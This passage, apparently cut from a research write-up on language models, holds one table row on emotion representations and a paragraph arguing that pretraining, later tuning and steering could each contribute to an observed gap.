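| Emotion representations | Probably present | Could go either way | Narrows, and by more than with other vectors |

The three explanations are compatible. A model learns its emotion representations from human writing, and later training could strengthen or weaken their influence on its answers. If the gap existed before tuning, widened with tuning and narrowed under steering, that would be evidence that all three contribute.
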